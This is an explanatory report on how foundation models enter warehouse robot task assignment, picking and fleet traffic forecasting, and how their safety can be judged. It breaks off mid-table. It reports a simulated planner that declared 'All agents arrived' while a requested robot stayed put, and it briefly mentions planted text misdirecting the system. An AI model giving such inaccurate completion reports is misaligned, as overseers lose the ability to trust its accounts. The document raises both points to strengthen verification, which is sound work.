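# Foundation models for task assignment and picking in warehouse robots, and how to judge their safety

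## How warehouse robots get and carry out their work

Warehouse robots move and handle goods in storage and shipping buildings. Some are wheeled robots that bring a shelf, cart or package to a person or another machine. Others are arms that take single items out of a container or put them away. Engineers have usually programmed both kinds for particular buildings, products and jobs. Warehouse operators are now starting to add foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. A foundation model may turn a worker's request into a job for a robot, forecast traffic on the warehouse floor, or control an arm directly. Anyone who has to approve one of these systems first needs to know which software made each decision before operators added the model.

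### From an order to a pick

*Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers Enables Humans and Robots* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes how Amazon handles an order, such as one for a book and a phone case. Software upstream of the warehouse turns the order into one or more shipments and assigns each to a building, which also sets the deadline for taking the items off the shelf. The shipment then joins a backlog at the building. Software that keeps such a backlog and records where each item is stored is generally called a warehouse management system.

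A scheduling program then selects some tens of minutes of work from the backlog and assigns each item a particular unit on a particular shelf. It can choose among units because Amazon scatters the same product over many mobile shelves, called pods. The program tries to keep the distance that robots drive per picked item low. It must also meet the due times, keep every storage zone supplied with work, and limit the number of half-picked orders, which take up space on a wall where items wait for the rest of their order. The book and the phone case may well come from different pods and be handled by different pickers.

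The scheduler uses mathematical optimisation, and none of the steps Allgor and colleagues describe uses a learned model. Treating the task as a single problem would involve about 3.8 million variables, so the program solves it in four phases, each narrowing the options for the next. The warehouse carries out only the first minute of the resulting schedule. The program then runs again with updated information and may assign a different pod to an item that nobody has picked yet. Any new source of tasks, including a language model, has to supply them to a plan that changes about once a minute.

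Software called the fleet manager then assigns jobs to mobile robots and directs their traffic. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary specification from the German car industry's association, sets out a common division of labour. The fleet manager chooses the robot for each transport order, resolves deadlocks, sends robots to charge and communicates with doors and lifts. The robot works out its position, drives the route, performs actions such as lifting a load, and reports its status.

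Whether the fleet manager or the robot plans the path depends on the type of robot. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) distinguishes automated guided vehicles, which follow predefined paths, from autonomous mobile robots, which can adapt to a changing environment. Under the VDA specification, the fleet manager calculates routes for robots that follow lines, while a freely navigating robot plans its own trajectory unless the fleet manager sends it one. An investigator would therefore look for the cause of a near miss in different software for each type.

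In the Amazon chain, the mobile robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the book. If an arm is doing the picking, software must first decide whether the item suits the arm. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a station like this at Amazon. Cameras elsewhere in the building photograph the compartments of each pod. An eligibility check uses these pictures to estimate whether the software can identify the item, whether other items obstruct it, whether there is room to move it out, and whether it has a surface for a suction cup. The warehouse software sends eligible picks to the robot station and the rest to people. Once the arm has extracted an item, conveyors bring it to a second robot, which places it in a box called a tote, and full totes go on to packing.

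### Inside a conventional picking cell

Classical automation is robot software built from separately engineered stages (perception, planning, control) for a fixed set of objects, places and tasks. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the 26 teams in a contest to pick items off a warehouse shelf, with questions that already treated perception separately from planning and control. Vulcan Pick has the same structure, although its set of objects is far from fixed. It picks from fabric pods whose compartments have elastic bands across the front, so one arm hooks the bands aside, then a second arm with a suction cup and a camera picks the item.

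The first stage is to find the item. The camera takes a colour and depth image, and a neural network outlines every object in the compartment and classifies it as free, blocked or lying under something else. A second network compares the outlined objects with reference photographs. It converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same product, and a matching algorithm then pairs the products with the outlines. A typical compartment holds between two and eight items and the warehouse record lists them, so the software only has to tell the phone case from the other items in the compartment. Recognition therefore depends on the stock record being right.

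To choose a grasp, the software builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and searches the item's surface for flat patches. It proposes suction positions at the centres of these patches, with the tool tilted by up to 15 degrees, producing about 1,000 candidates per item on average. It discards those that would collide with something or risk touching a neighbouring item, then scores the rest for even contact, alignment with the surface and closeness to the item's centre. The engineers wrote these criteria by hand, each for a physical reason. For example, an item held off-centre tends to rotate, which can break the seal.

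The planner then places waypoints, positions for the tool to pass through, at preset distances from each grasp it considers. It chooses the highest-scoring grasp for which the arm can reach every waypoint without a collision. If there is no such grasp, the cell cancels the pick, releases the pod and returns the request to a manual station.

The arm's movement is simple by comparison. It travels in straight lines between waypoints until the suction cup grips the item. It then follows a fixed sequence, moving towards the middle of the compartment to clear the metal frame, up over the fabric lip, and out.

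In many older cells, the arm did all of this using only the first image. According to Park and colleagues, that was good enough for rigid objects of known shape that the robot could lift without disturbing anything else. On a dense shelf, the first touch may move everything, so Vulcan Pick checks its result during the movement. A pressure sensor shows whether the seal holds, and the camera tracks every item ten times a second. If the cup loses the item, the software computes a new grasp from the item's latest position. If a neighbouring item starts to slide out as well, the arm stops and puts the items back.

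### Machine learning before foundation models

Two of the components just described are neural networks, so warehouse robots were already using machine learning before foundation models arrived. Grasp selection best shows the shift to learned methods. *OptiGrasp* (2024) reviews the older approaches: physical models of how a suction cup holds, and the simple rule of aiming at the middle of the object, which did well in Amazon's robotics contests. Learned methods came later. One of them, Dex-Net 3.0, uses synthetic training data to propose points where the cup will seal and hold against forces and twisting.

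Amazon's package-handling arm, Robin, used learning more narrowly, to rank proposed picks. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a network that uses a square image patch around each proposed pick point to estimate whether the pick will succeed. One version first orders the packages by which lie on top of which, and uses the estimate only to break ties. Because the network only scores existing proposals, its errors can lead the robot to choose a bad pick but not to make a movement that wasn't proposed.

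This older kind of learning is no longer clearly separate from foundation models. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) describes a network trained like a foundation model, but on narrow data. The network first learns to reconstruct images from the picking scenes, and further training then teaches it to predict whether a pick will succeed. Vulcan Pick includes an actual foundation model. Its eligibility check contains a fine-tuned version of Depth Anything, which estimates distances from a single photograph. (Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data from one particular task or site.) A cell can therefore contain a foundation model and still be classical automation in most respects, so the model's presence matters less than what its output controls.

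### Three systems that share the name "AI"

A policy is the function, learned or programmed, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Vulcan Pick's extraction sequence, including its rules for retrying, is a programmed policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) contains a learned policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot movement commands.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines a vision-language-action (VLA) model as one that takes both images and language as input and generates control commands directly. This excludes models that only select from a set of ready-made skills, such as a language model that reads "fetch the blue tote" and calls an existing routine, even if it handles odd phrasing well. It also excludes learned policies that work from images alone. *Vision-Language-Action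 (VLA) Models* (Sapkota, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition that also includes models that output "high-level action sequences", so buyers who see the term in a brochure should ask which definition the supplier is using. The strict definition is more useful for judging safety, because engineers can test twenty ready-made routines one by one but have no such list to test when a model generates its own movements.

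With that boundary in place, the systems that suppliers advertise as warehouse AI fall into three groups.

| System | Input | Output | What stands between the output and a moving machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that produces a task | A worker's words | A job, such as moving a cart to a station | The fleet manager, then the robot's own navigation |
| Model that forecasts traffic | Recent positions, goals and loads of the robots | Likely movements over the next seconds or minutes | A planner that uses the forecast, then the fleet manager and the robot |
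| VLA | Camera images and a text instruction | Movement commands | The motor controller, plus any limits that engineers have put around the model |

Amazon's new version of Proteus, a floor robot that moves heavy carts, takes its tasks in plain language. Amazon is piloting it in its labs, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. Scott Dresser, a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, said, "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." Conventionally, the scheduler and the fleet manager divide those three decisions between them. It is unclear from this description whether the new model makes all three itself or passes a request to the scheduler and fleet manager. An assessor would have to find out, because a wrong priority delays an order, while a wrong route can send a heavy cart through an area full of people.

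*DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, belongs to the second group. It is a set of four models trained on movement data from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots to predict what the robots on a floor will do next, much as a language model learns to fill in missing text. The developers hope to adapt the models to jobs such as congestion forecasting and routing. The data are broad but cover only warehouse traffic, so "foundation model" describes the training method more than the range of knowledge. In the setting the developers describe, a central coordinator still assigns the tasks.

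The third group replaces the largest part of the conventional cell. A VLA can take over the choice of grasp, the path and the movement together, leaving no ranked list of grasps or set of waypoints for other software to check before the arm moves.

### Operating domain, safety function and intervention

An operating domain is the written set of conditions (objects, layout, lighting, people present) in which a system is meant to work. For Vulcan Pick, it would cover fabric pods up to 2,574 mm high, items up to 2.27 kg, and the four tests of the eligibility check. An item's weight is on record, but whether another item obstructs the phone case is estimated from a photograph, and some unsuitable items get through. The station therefore checks again before committing to a pick, using a better camera and with the bands out of the way.

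A safety function is one whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The usual warehouse example is a mobile robot's protective stop, in which a scanner detects a person close ahead and the robot brakes. Many sensible checks are not safety functions. Vulcan Pick's arms stop on abnormally high forces, which Park and colleagues say is to prevent damage and failures. That stop should not count as protection for a worker's hand unless someone has designed and assessed it for that purpose. The same caution applies to stop commands from the fleet manager. VDA states that its specification is not a safety standard, and the interface sends orders over a wireless network on a best-effort basis. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last point the fleet manager has released, so protection for a person in its way has to work without the network.

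An intervention occurs when a person must help, correct or restart the robot. For example, according to Amazon's page about Vulcan, the robot can identify an item it cannot move and call on a human colleague to take over. A pick that the eligibility check sends to a manual station in advance does not count as an intervention, because the robot never gets the job. A supplier could therefore reduce the number of interventions by making the check stricter, so the count means little without the share of work that went to people from the start.

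### Why operators want more flexible robots

According to Park and colleagues, a single building holds millions of unique products and the range is continuously updated, so preparing a visual model of each one is impractical. Vulcan Pick identifies products that its network never saw in training, provided that reference photographs exist. Sapkota and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat changing stock as a main weakness of older systems and say that those systems need retraining after even slight shifts in surroundings or goals. Changing stock is a good reason to use learned recognition, but a weaker reason to have a VLA control the arm's movements.

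Unusual items make a better case for foundation models. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) covers the reverse of picking, putting items into densely packed pods, and reports that the variety of items and strict demands for speed and few defects had kept robots out of this job. In picking, a book shelved spine out gives a suction cup very little surface to grip. To solve this, Amazon's team built a prototype blade that slides between items and grips them with suction along its side. But the blade needs its own motions and control software, and it doesn't help with other awkward shapes.

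Park and colleagues improved their system by repeatedly finding the most common failure and adding or refining a behaviour to deal with it. This worked well while failures came in clusters. They expect it to become less effective as the remaining causes become more specialised, so they explored learned policies, which can pick up a behaviour from further training examples. Kawaharazuka and colleagues hope more broadly that a general policy will need little or no new data for a new task, though they also expect most users to fine-tune with expert demonstrations of their own task. Some of the time engineers spend adding and refining behaviours may therefore shift to recording demonstrations.

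Mobile robots have a similar problem. Engadget notes that before the upgrade to Proteus, directing such a robot took custom software. A worker who wanted something the software's designers had not foreseen, such as moving a cart around a spill to a different station, would have had to wait for someone to program it or push the cart by hand.

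## Turning a worker's sentence into a robot's task

Amazon presented the new Proteus, which takes requests in plain language, near London on 4 June 2026. The original robot works only in dock areas, where it moves carts that can weigh close to 400 kg. According to Amazon's announcement, the new one can work anywhere on a site where goods need moving, for example bringing in arriving containers or moving them between workstations. The announcement's only detail about what the robot decides for itself is Dresser's remark about priority, route and timing.

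Amazon plans to move the new Proteus robot from its laboratories to European sites in the first half of 2027. The Next Web's *Amazon's new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026) points out that only this rollout will test whether the robot works as smoothly on a live floor as in a lab. Amazon already uses Proteus at 25 US sites according to its announcement, or 24 according to The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026). But those sites use the older version, so their record doesn't show how often the new one will misunderstand a worker.

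Amazon has not published which language model the robot uses, how often it misunderstands a request, whether workers speak or type, who may give it orders, or whether it repeats the task back before driving off. Anyone approving the system should ask for all of this, because they can't learn it from a demonstration in which the robot understands ten requests.

Workers could already instruct some picking robots in plain language. In 2023 the German company Sereact released PickGPT, which combines a large language model with the company's computer vision. Sereact claims that the system needs no programming or training, according to a profile in The Robot Report for its 2024 innovation awards, but the profile includes no success rates. PickGPT matches an operator's words to products in view of its cameras. Proteus's job is harder in one respect, because a request may concern a load or a dock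 at the other end of the building.

### From a sentence to a filled-in task

Suppose a worker says, "Take that cage to dock 4 before the lorry leaves." (A cage is a wheeled cart with mesh sides.) Software first has to turn the speech into text, and "four" and "fourteen" are easy to confuse in a noisy building. Typing avoids this problem, but workers can misspell words. In *PIP-LLM*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten typed commands, ten times each, on a system that controlled 12 robots moving products between shelves in a simulated warehouse. The system handled odd wording well: a command that asked for "a quartet of product2 and a trio of product3" succeeded every time. Two deliberately misspelt commands succeeded only eight and seven times out of ten, because the language model sometimes took "prodcut3" for a new product or "shelve4" for an extra shelf.

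A simple program can catch that kind of mistake by comparing every name with the site's list of products and shelves, but it will miss a mistaken "fourteen" if the building has a dock 14.

The next step is to resolve references, which means working out what "that cage" and "the lorry" stand for. The software needs data on where the worker is standing, which cages are nearby and which lorry is due to leave from dock 4. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an operator's chat messages into plans for 20 simulated robots. Its language model could call eight approved functions, for example to look up the robots' current positions and tasks. In 12 of the 13 main runs with a language model, it called none of them. The simulated robots still finished those missions, but a model that skips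 the lookup has no reliable way to identify "that cage". An assessor should therefore check the logs to see whether the model actually makes the lookups.

The software then fills in a structured task, a record with fixed fields that other programs can read. For the worker's sentence it might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Move a load | The worker's words |
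| Load | Cage C-118 | The worker's position and the cages nearby |
| Destination | Dock 4 | The worker's words, matched to the site map |
| Deadline | 14:20 | The departure schedule for dock 4 |
| Priority | Normal | The site's rules for this kind of job |
| Requester | Badge 2071 | The worker's login |

Fixed fields limit what the model can tell robots to do. In Tuzov and colleagues' system, a plan can only send robots to places, form them into a group, disband the group or do nothing. It can combine these actions in sequence or in parallel. The team tested how reliably different language models produce such plans, using 44 test cases with five attempts at each. Models running on the team's own computer passed between 70.0% and 87.3% of the time, and the best model hosted elsewhere passed 95.0% of the time.

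Of the 259 failed responses from the local models, 81 had a faulty plan structure and another 34 could not be read as data. Software can reject such responses before any robot moves, so they mainly cause delay. The passes deserve more suspicion. One test case checked that the plan named the right robots and gave them the right number of separate goals, but not that the goals were the coordinates the operator had asked for, so a plan that sent every robot to the wrong place could have passed.

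Once the fields are filled in, ordinary software should check them against the site's data. It should confirm that cage C-118 exists, is light enough for the robot and isn't already assigned to another one, and that dock 4 is open. The software also has to check whether the speaker is authorised to make the request. A site might let any picker move a cage between workstations but let only a dock supervisor send one to an outbound lorry. That check should use the worker's login or badge and a list of permissions, because anyone can say "the shift manager wants this done now". Planted or malicious text in anything the model reads can also misdirect the system. Requests for priority need similar checks. Amazon's existing scheduler weighs due times across the whole building, and it can no longer do that if every worker can move a job to the front by calling it urgent.

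After a robot has been found for the job, the system should confirm the task with the worker in a message generated from the filled-in fields, since the robot will act on these. A message such as "Cage C-118 from station 12 to dock 14, by 15:05?" gives the worker a chance to notice a wrong dock, which "OK, on my way" does not.

The system's final report should also be checked against the original request. In one simulation by Tuzov and colleagues, the path planner reported "All agents arrived" while a robot the operator had requested was still at its starting point. The system had replanned and dropped that robot from the group whose arrival it checked. Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately. For a single cage, this means comparing the delivery with what the worker first asked for, not with the latest version of the plan.

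### Who chooses the robot

A language model can fill in the task and leave the choice of robot to other software, or it can choose the robot as well. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a system in which a central language model does both, reading an operator's description and distributing the work among three robots. The operator may name a robot for each job or simply say that three plates have to go in the trash. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt lists three robots with no work yet and expected success rates of 80%, 60% and 40%. The model picks the robot with the 80% rate, explaining that there is no imbalance in workload to consider. A few lines of conventional code would make the same choice every time.

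The conventional approach treats the choice as an assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of giving task j to robot i, for example in minutes, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 if it doesn't. The solver then has to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

so that every task has exactly one robot (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each j) and, in the simplest version, no robot has more than one task (Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each i). Take three robots and three tasks with these costs in minutes:

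| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| R2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| R3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

If the robots took their quickest remaining task in turn, R1 would take A, R2 would take B and R3 would be left with C, for a total of 4 + 5 + 9 = 18 minutes. The best of the six possible assignments gives C to R1, B to R2 and A to R3, for 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 minutes. R1 has to give up its quickest task for the fleet to save time. With 20 robots and 20 tasks there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, but exact methods find the best one without trying them all. The result depends on the accuracy of the time estimates. Traffic affects how long tasks take, and forecasting models such as DeepFleet might improve the estimates.

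Real allocators add to this basic form. Shi and colleagues use one that minimises first the largest travel cost of any robot and then the total, so that a few robots don't do all the driving. *FLEET* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) lets a robot take several tasks in sequence, rules out tasks the robot lacks the equipment for, and keeps tasks in their required order.

Shi and colleagues tested how using a language model to assign tasks affects robot teams. In a simulated household, they gave the teams 89 commands of three kinds, from simple combinations of chores to vague hints. They then replaced their solver with a language model and kept the rest of the system the same. Success rates stayed at 93%, 87% and 68% for the three kinds of command, but the longest distance any robot travelled rose by 21% to 23%, and the average distance by 23% to 35%.

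Other results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In simulations by Tuzov and colleagues, a five-task mission took an average of 204 simulated seconds with a fixed assignment, compared with 252 and 260 seconds when a language model planned it. The runs also used different software versions, so the allocation may not explain the whole gap. Rivera and colleagues compared their system, which assigns tasks with a solver, with SMART-LLM, which assigns them with a language model. Teams of two completed 59% of tasks with the solver and 57% with SMART-LLM. The solver did better when teammates had different abilities (67% against 60%) but slightly worse when tasks had to happen in a certain order (53% against 56%), which is surprising because solvers are good at enforcing an order.

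On this evidence, a solver reduces driving but does not clearly increase the number of tasks completed. Its bigger advantage for judging safety is that its constraints are written down. An engineer can read the rule that no robot may take a load above its limit and test whether the solver enforces it.

That advantage shrinks if a language model supplies the solver's numbers. In the system by Rivera and colleagues, the model scores how well each robot suits each task, and the solver includes these scores in its objective function. Success fell from 59% to 39% when the team gave every robot the same score. The scores were useful in homes, where nobody has written down what each robot can do. In a warehouse, the load limits and lifting gear are on record, so the solver should use those records instead of a model's estimate.

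Leaving allocation to a solver also takes little time. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a field trial in which three operators directed eight robots, including drones and legged robots. The operators took 14 seconds on average to get candidate plans for a task from the language model, and the solver then assigned the robots in half a second. Each operator still intervened 16 times on average through a tablet, so talking to the robots in plain language did not free the operators for other work.

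Language models can also help assign tasks without making live decisions. In *Late Autumn* (2026), model agents rewrite a general planner, including the part that assigns tasks, to suit one warehouse. Engineers can then test the rewritten planner like any other software before it directs a robot.

### A valid plan for the wrong dock

Suppose task C is the worker's cage, and the speech recognition turns "dock four" into "dock fourteen", which is a four-minute longer drive from the cage. Whichever robot takes the cage has to make that drive, so all three times for task C rise by four minutes, to 11, 12 and 13. The solver returns the same assignment, now with a total of 19 minutes, which is the true minimum for the times it received. Adding the same amount to a whole column never changes which assignment is best, because every assignment includes exactly one entry from that column.

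Nothing about the result looks wrong. Each task has one robot, the cage is light enough, and dock 14 exists and is open. Even the deadline is plausible, because the software has looked up the lorry at dock 14. If dock 14 were closer than dock 4, the total would have gone down and the mistaken plan would have looked like an improvement. A feasibility check can't catch this mistake, because it tests only whether the robots can carry out the plan and has no information about what the worker wanted.

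Tuzov and colleagues recorded a similar case. An operator asked for robots to line up in a column, one behind the other. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the model positioned them side by side in a row 4.5 metres wide. The plan passed the format checks, and the robots assembled in the wrong shape. The path planner then rejected the next move because it found no route for a group that size. In a wider hall, it might well have accepted the move.

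Engineers can write rules against mistakes they have seen. Three of the 13 plans from the main language-model runs sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already handling, which the plan format allowed. Tuzov and colleagues wrote a rule that keeps the robot assigned the onward delivery and cancels the other's pickup. Two earlier runs had stalled with four of five tasks done, and reruns with the new rule succeeded. The team counted the reruns in place of the failures, so the published result, in which all 18 runs met their goals, is not a success rate, as the team makes clear.

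Such rules won't catch a cage sent to dock 14 instead of dock 4, because sending a cage to dock 14 is normal. The software needs a separate source of information about where the cage should go. The warehouse management system may provide it. If the cage's contents belong to a shipment leaving from dock 4, the software can flag the mismatch. When a job exists only because a worker asked for it, the worker is the only such source.

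### When the robot should ask

A system that asks about every request avoids many misunderstandings, but workers would soon stop reading the questions. Conformal prediction can limit questions to the cases where they are needed. It uses past cases to set an uncertainty threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate, provided that new cases resemble the past ones. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that take their plans from a language model, in a method called KnowNo.

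KnowNo turns the decision into a multiple-choice question. The language model proposes four possible actions, the software adds a fifth option for "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. These probabilities need not be trustworthy, since the next step corrects for that. Engineers collect N past requests for which they know the right answer. For each request they calculate a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly. They also choose an acceptable error rate, ε. The threshold is then

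q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the N scores,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For a new request, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks for help.

With 400 past requests and an error rate of 15%, (400 + 1) × 0.85 is 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the cut-off is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. When the worker says "that cage", the model might give 0.62 to the cage next to the worker, 0.30 to the one behind it, 0.05 to an empty one by the wall and the remaining 0.03 to other options. The first two are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which of them the worker means. If the model had given the second cage 0.20, the robot would have taken the first without asking.

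The right answer will be among the remaining options in at least 1 − ε of cases. This guarantee applies to many requests taken together, not to any single one. With 400 past cases, the method can't support an error rate below about 1 in 400, because the formula would then require a 401st score. A site with 1,000 requests a day that wants fewer than one misunderstanding a day would need at least 1,000 past cases, and its robots would probably have to ask workers a lot of questions.

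In their tests, Ren and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as asking a robot in an office kitchen to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of two bowls was metal. The system settled on a right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, compared with 62% when the robot always took the most likely option without asking. But it needed help in 67% of trials and completed the task in only 76%, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In a sorting task with several steps, the robot reached 74% against a target of 75%, and asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Warehouse requests should be less ambiguous than these. Still, a buyer should ask for both the error rate and the share of requests that lead to a question, since a supplier can improve either one by making the other worse.

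The language models that Ren and colleagues used are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target but asked for help more often, in 86% of cases.

The guarantee also holds only if new requests come from the same mix as the past ones, so a site that opens a new dock or takes on seasonal staff should collect new cases. Labelling 400 single-step examples took Ren and colleagues only about an hour and a half. The guarantee also requires that the text given to the model describe the scene correctly and that the person answer the robot's questions correctly.

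The condition about the text fails when the speech recognition software gets the dock wrong. If the transcript wrongly reads "dock 14", the model may give that option a probability of 0.99, and the robot will not ask. Engineers can bring such errors within the guarantee by running the past cases through the same speech recognition, in the same noise, and labelling them with what the worker meant. But the method then only keeps the overall error rate below ε, and confident errors of this kind could make up all of it. For jobs where a wrong destination is dangerous, the robot should read the task back every time, whatever the probabilities.

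Later work extends conformal prediction beyond a single robot choosing from a list. Shi and colleagues cite a planner by Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) that applies it to teams of robots. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses it when translating instructions into a formal language that allows a different kind of check.

### Checking a plan against site rules

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Besides "and" and "not", it has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A site could use it to write down rules and requests like these:

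- always not (robot in aisle 7)
- eventually (cage C-118 at dock 4)
- not (robot in loading bay) until (dock door open)

A plan is a sequence of states, such as where the robot and the cage are after each move. A program can check whether the sequence satisfies each formula without using a language model. If the planned route goes through aisle 7, the program rejects it, no matter how the worker phrased the request. Some systems also use the formula to find a plan. *LTLCodeGen* (2025), for example, translates a navigation instruction into a formula free of syntax errors and then computes a path that satisfies it.

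The weak point is the translation from the worker's sentence to a formula. "Eventually (cage C-118 at dock 14)" is well formed, but it could still misstate what the worker asked for. *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) tested translation on 7,500 instructions paired with correct formulas, and measured separately how many of the model's formulas were well formed and how many were logically equivalent to the correct one. Forcing the model to follow the grammar guaranteed well-formed formulas, but the model got more of them right when the researchers only showed it the grammar in the prompt. Tuzov and colleagues saw a more extreme effect when they required one small model to follow their plan format. Its pass rate fell from 87.3% to 19.1%, although another small model improved from 70.0% to 77.7%. Buyers should therefore be wary of a supplier who offers "100% valid output" as evidence that the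 system understands its users.

Deadlines such as "before the lorry leaves" seem to be particularly hard to translate. In *Automatic MILP Model Construction for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (2025), language models wrote the constraints of an allocation problem, a similar task in a different formal language. After fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters got four types of constraint right every time, but only 70% on deadlines and on maximum intervals between tasks. A comparable model scored between 10% and 20%. Basic temporal logic describes the order of events, not clock time, so it can't directly express "by 14:20". A site would need an extended version or a separate check of the deadline.

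*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) breaks the translation into questions with fixed answers and uses a small classifier to answer them, instead of generating free text. On three benchmarks, this method was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and it used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. That makes it practical to translate workers' requests on the robot itself, without sending them to a remote server.

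Translation errors matter less if engineers write the site's prohibitions, such as the rule about aisle 7, once and have them reviewed. The language model then translates only the worker's request. If it mistranslates the request, the cage may end up at the wrong dock, but the planned route will still avoid aisle 7. A worker's sentence should never be able to add an exception to these rules, which is another reason to check authority through the login.

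The program checks only the plan, not the robot's movements, so it doesn't protect a person who steps into the route. It also has to run again whenever the plan changes. If the scheduler reassigns work every minute, the robot may drive a different route from the one that passed the check when the worker confirmed the task.

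## Forecasting and coordinating fleet traffic

A robot's route depends on where hundreds of other robots are going. Congestion occurs when robots slow each other down, for example by queueing at a crossing. In a deadlock, robots stop altogether because each is waiting for another to move. Collision avoidance doesn't prevent either problem and can cause them, since a robot that stops to avoid a crash blocks whatever is behind it. According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, a firm may have to shut a whole warehouse for hours while people clear a jam.

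### Planning paths that don't conflict

The classical approach, multi-agent path finding, divides the floor into cells and time into equal steps. The planner looks for a path for each robot such that

πᵢ(t) ≠ πⱼ(t) for every pair of different robots i and j and every step t,

where πᵢ(t) is the cell that robot i occupies at step t. Most versions also forbid two robots to swap cells in one step, because they would meet head-on.

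One method, conflict-based search, first finds the best path for each robot on its own. If R1 and R2 would both enter a crossing at step 3, the planner considers barring either R1 or R2 from the crossing at that step. It finds a new path for the barred robot in each case, continues with the option with the shorter total travel time, and repeats this until no conflicts remain. The number of options can double with each conflict, so a crowded floor may take too long to solve. Prioritised planning is quicker. It ranks the robots and plans each one's path around the paths of those ranked above it. But it can fail even when a solution exists, because a higher-ranked robot may block a lower-ranked one's only route.

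Any complete plan from either method is free of conflicts in the planner's model of the floor, but real robots don't follow the model exactly. *Coordinating Large-Scale Robot Networks with Motion and Communication Uncertainties for Logistics Applications* (2019) points out that robots would have to keep strictly to schedule for such a plan to work, although nobody can accurately predict how long they will spend loading, driving and waiting. If R1 takes four extra seconds to lift a pod, it may reach the crossing at the same time as R2. Supply Chain Dive describes a planner from the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics that makes only the first part of each path free of collisions and then replans.

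Fleet size is a further problem. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Planning for multiple robots in congested environments* describes a planner that allows for uncertain travel times and scales to 15 robots, whereas Amazon's larger floors have a couple of thousand. In 2023, according to Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, the company's path planner handled each robot separately and ignored interactions between them.

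### What DeepFleet learns and predicts

DeepFleet predicts those interactions from recorded traffic instead of simulating the robots. Simulation is possible in principle because Amazon knows what software its robots run, but Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and that the fleet already uses all the available time to optimise its plans.

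The training data include each robot's position, heading and goal, whether it is carrying anything, and the layout of the floor. The data come from storage floors, where robots carry pods, and sortation floors, where they carry packages to chutes. The models use recent movements to predict each robot's next action, such as driving forward, turning, loading, unloading or waiting. Software then feeds each prediction back in as input to forecast the next step. The four models differ mainly in how they represent the other robots.

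The robot-centric model handles one robot at a time. Its input covers the robot's last five states and actions, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor markers and the 100 nearest objects, such as pods. All positions are relative to the robot, so the same arrangement of traffic gives the same input in any aisle. The model has 97 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Amazon trained it on about 5 million robot-hours of data.

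The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but its input includes every other robot and every location on the floor, however far away. Training determines how much weight each gets. The input also includes the robot's last ten states and actions. The model has 840 million parameters and was trained on about 700,000 robot-hours.

The image-floor model represents the floor as a video in which each cell is a pixel, so neighbouring robots appear as nearby pixels. Separate channels record features such as whether a cell contains a robot and whether that robot is loaded. The model predicts the next image from the previous 60 seconds of images. It has 900 million parameters and was trained on about 3 million robot-hours of data.

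The graph-floor model represents the floor as a network of locations joined by the permitted movements between them. Each location holds the data of any robot on it, and the model passes information along the connections, so it can account for one-way aisles and bottlenecks. It has only 13 million parameters, uses only four seconds of history, and was trained on about 2 million robot-hours of data.

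Amazon tested the models on seven days of traffic from seven floors that it had kept out of the training data. Each forecast covered 60 seconds. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Model | Position error (metres) | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
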